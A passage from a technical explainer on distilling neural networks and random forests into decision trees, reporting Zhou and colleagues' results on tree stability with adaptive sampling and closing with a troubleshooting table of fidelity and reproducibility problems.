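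Zhou and colleagues tested this on eight data sets with a random forest as the oracle. They grew 100 trees from each forest, with up to five levels of tests, α = 0.1 and at most 500,000 inputs per node. For comparison, they grew trees from a single sample nine times the size of the training data. They counted two trees as the same only if their features and thresholds matched.

| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, single sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Runs giving the commonest tree, adaptive sample |
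|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

The adaptive trees were much more stable, but both kinds agreed with the forest at similar rates, generally around 80% or more. In a separate simulation, agreement was about 95% whether the maximum was 10,000, 100,000 or a million inputs per node, but only a maximum of a million produced the same tree every time. TREPAN's 10,000 inputs per node may be enough for fidelity but too few for a reproducible tree, especially since its m-of-n search has many more candidate splits that could nearly tie.

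The method controls only the variation from drawing artificial inputs. Retraining the network on new data could still change the tree.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, test whole trees instead of single splits. They grow 100 candidate trees from different artificial samples, group those that test the same features in the same positions, and increase the sample size until the best group would probably be the best again if the process were repeated. With three levels of tests, the share of runs that produced the most common structure rose from 44% to 100% on mammography data and from 11% to 94% on breast-cancer data. With seven levels on the breast-cancer data, the method no longer made the trees more stable, because too many candidates performed almost equally well.

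They also tried drawing each feature independently, which made the choice of structure more stable for trees with three levels but not for deeper ones. Independent draws cover more combinations of features, so they reveal more differences between candidates. But those differences may involve inputs that never occur, so a tree can be reproducible for reasons unrelated to real patients.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

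| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier easily finds impossible combinations among the artificial inputs | The generator ignores links between features | Use a joint model or sample close to real examples |
| Fidelity is high on artificial inputs but low on real ones | The tree uses its nodes on unrealistic inputs | Add unlabelled real inputs or reduce the artificial share |
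| A tree grown from real inputs gets less faithful as it grows | Too few examples reach the lower nodes | Stop earlier or add artificial inputs |
| The tree grown from real inputs alone is the most faithful | The artificial inputs are misleading | Leave them out or change the generator |
| Fidelity is barely above that of a constant prediction | One class dominates, or the tree misses the rarer class | Report fidelity for each class and allow more nodes |
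| Fidelity is low with every source | The network is too complicated for a tree of this size | Allow more nodes, m-of-n tests or equations in the leaves |
| Repeated runs give different trees with similar fidelity | Several splits are nearly tied | Draw more inputs per split, grow a shallower tree or interpret only the tests that recur |
| Thresholds fall in wide gaps between real values | The program takes thresholds only from the few real examples at a node | Take thresholds from the whole sample |
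| Fidelity drops at a new site | Inputs that were rare or absent before have become common | Query the network with unlabelled inputs from that site and grow a new tree |
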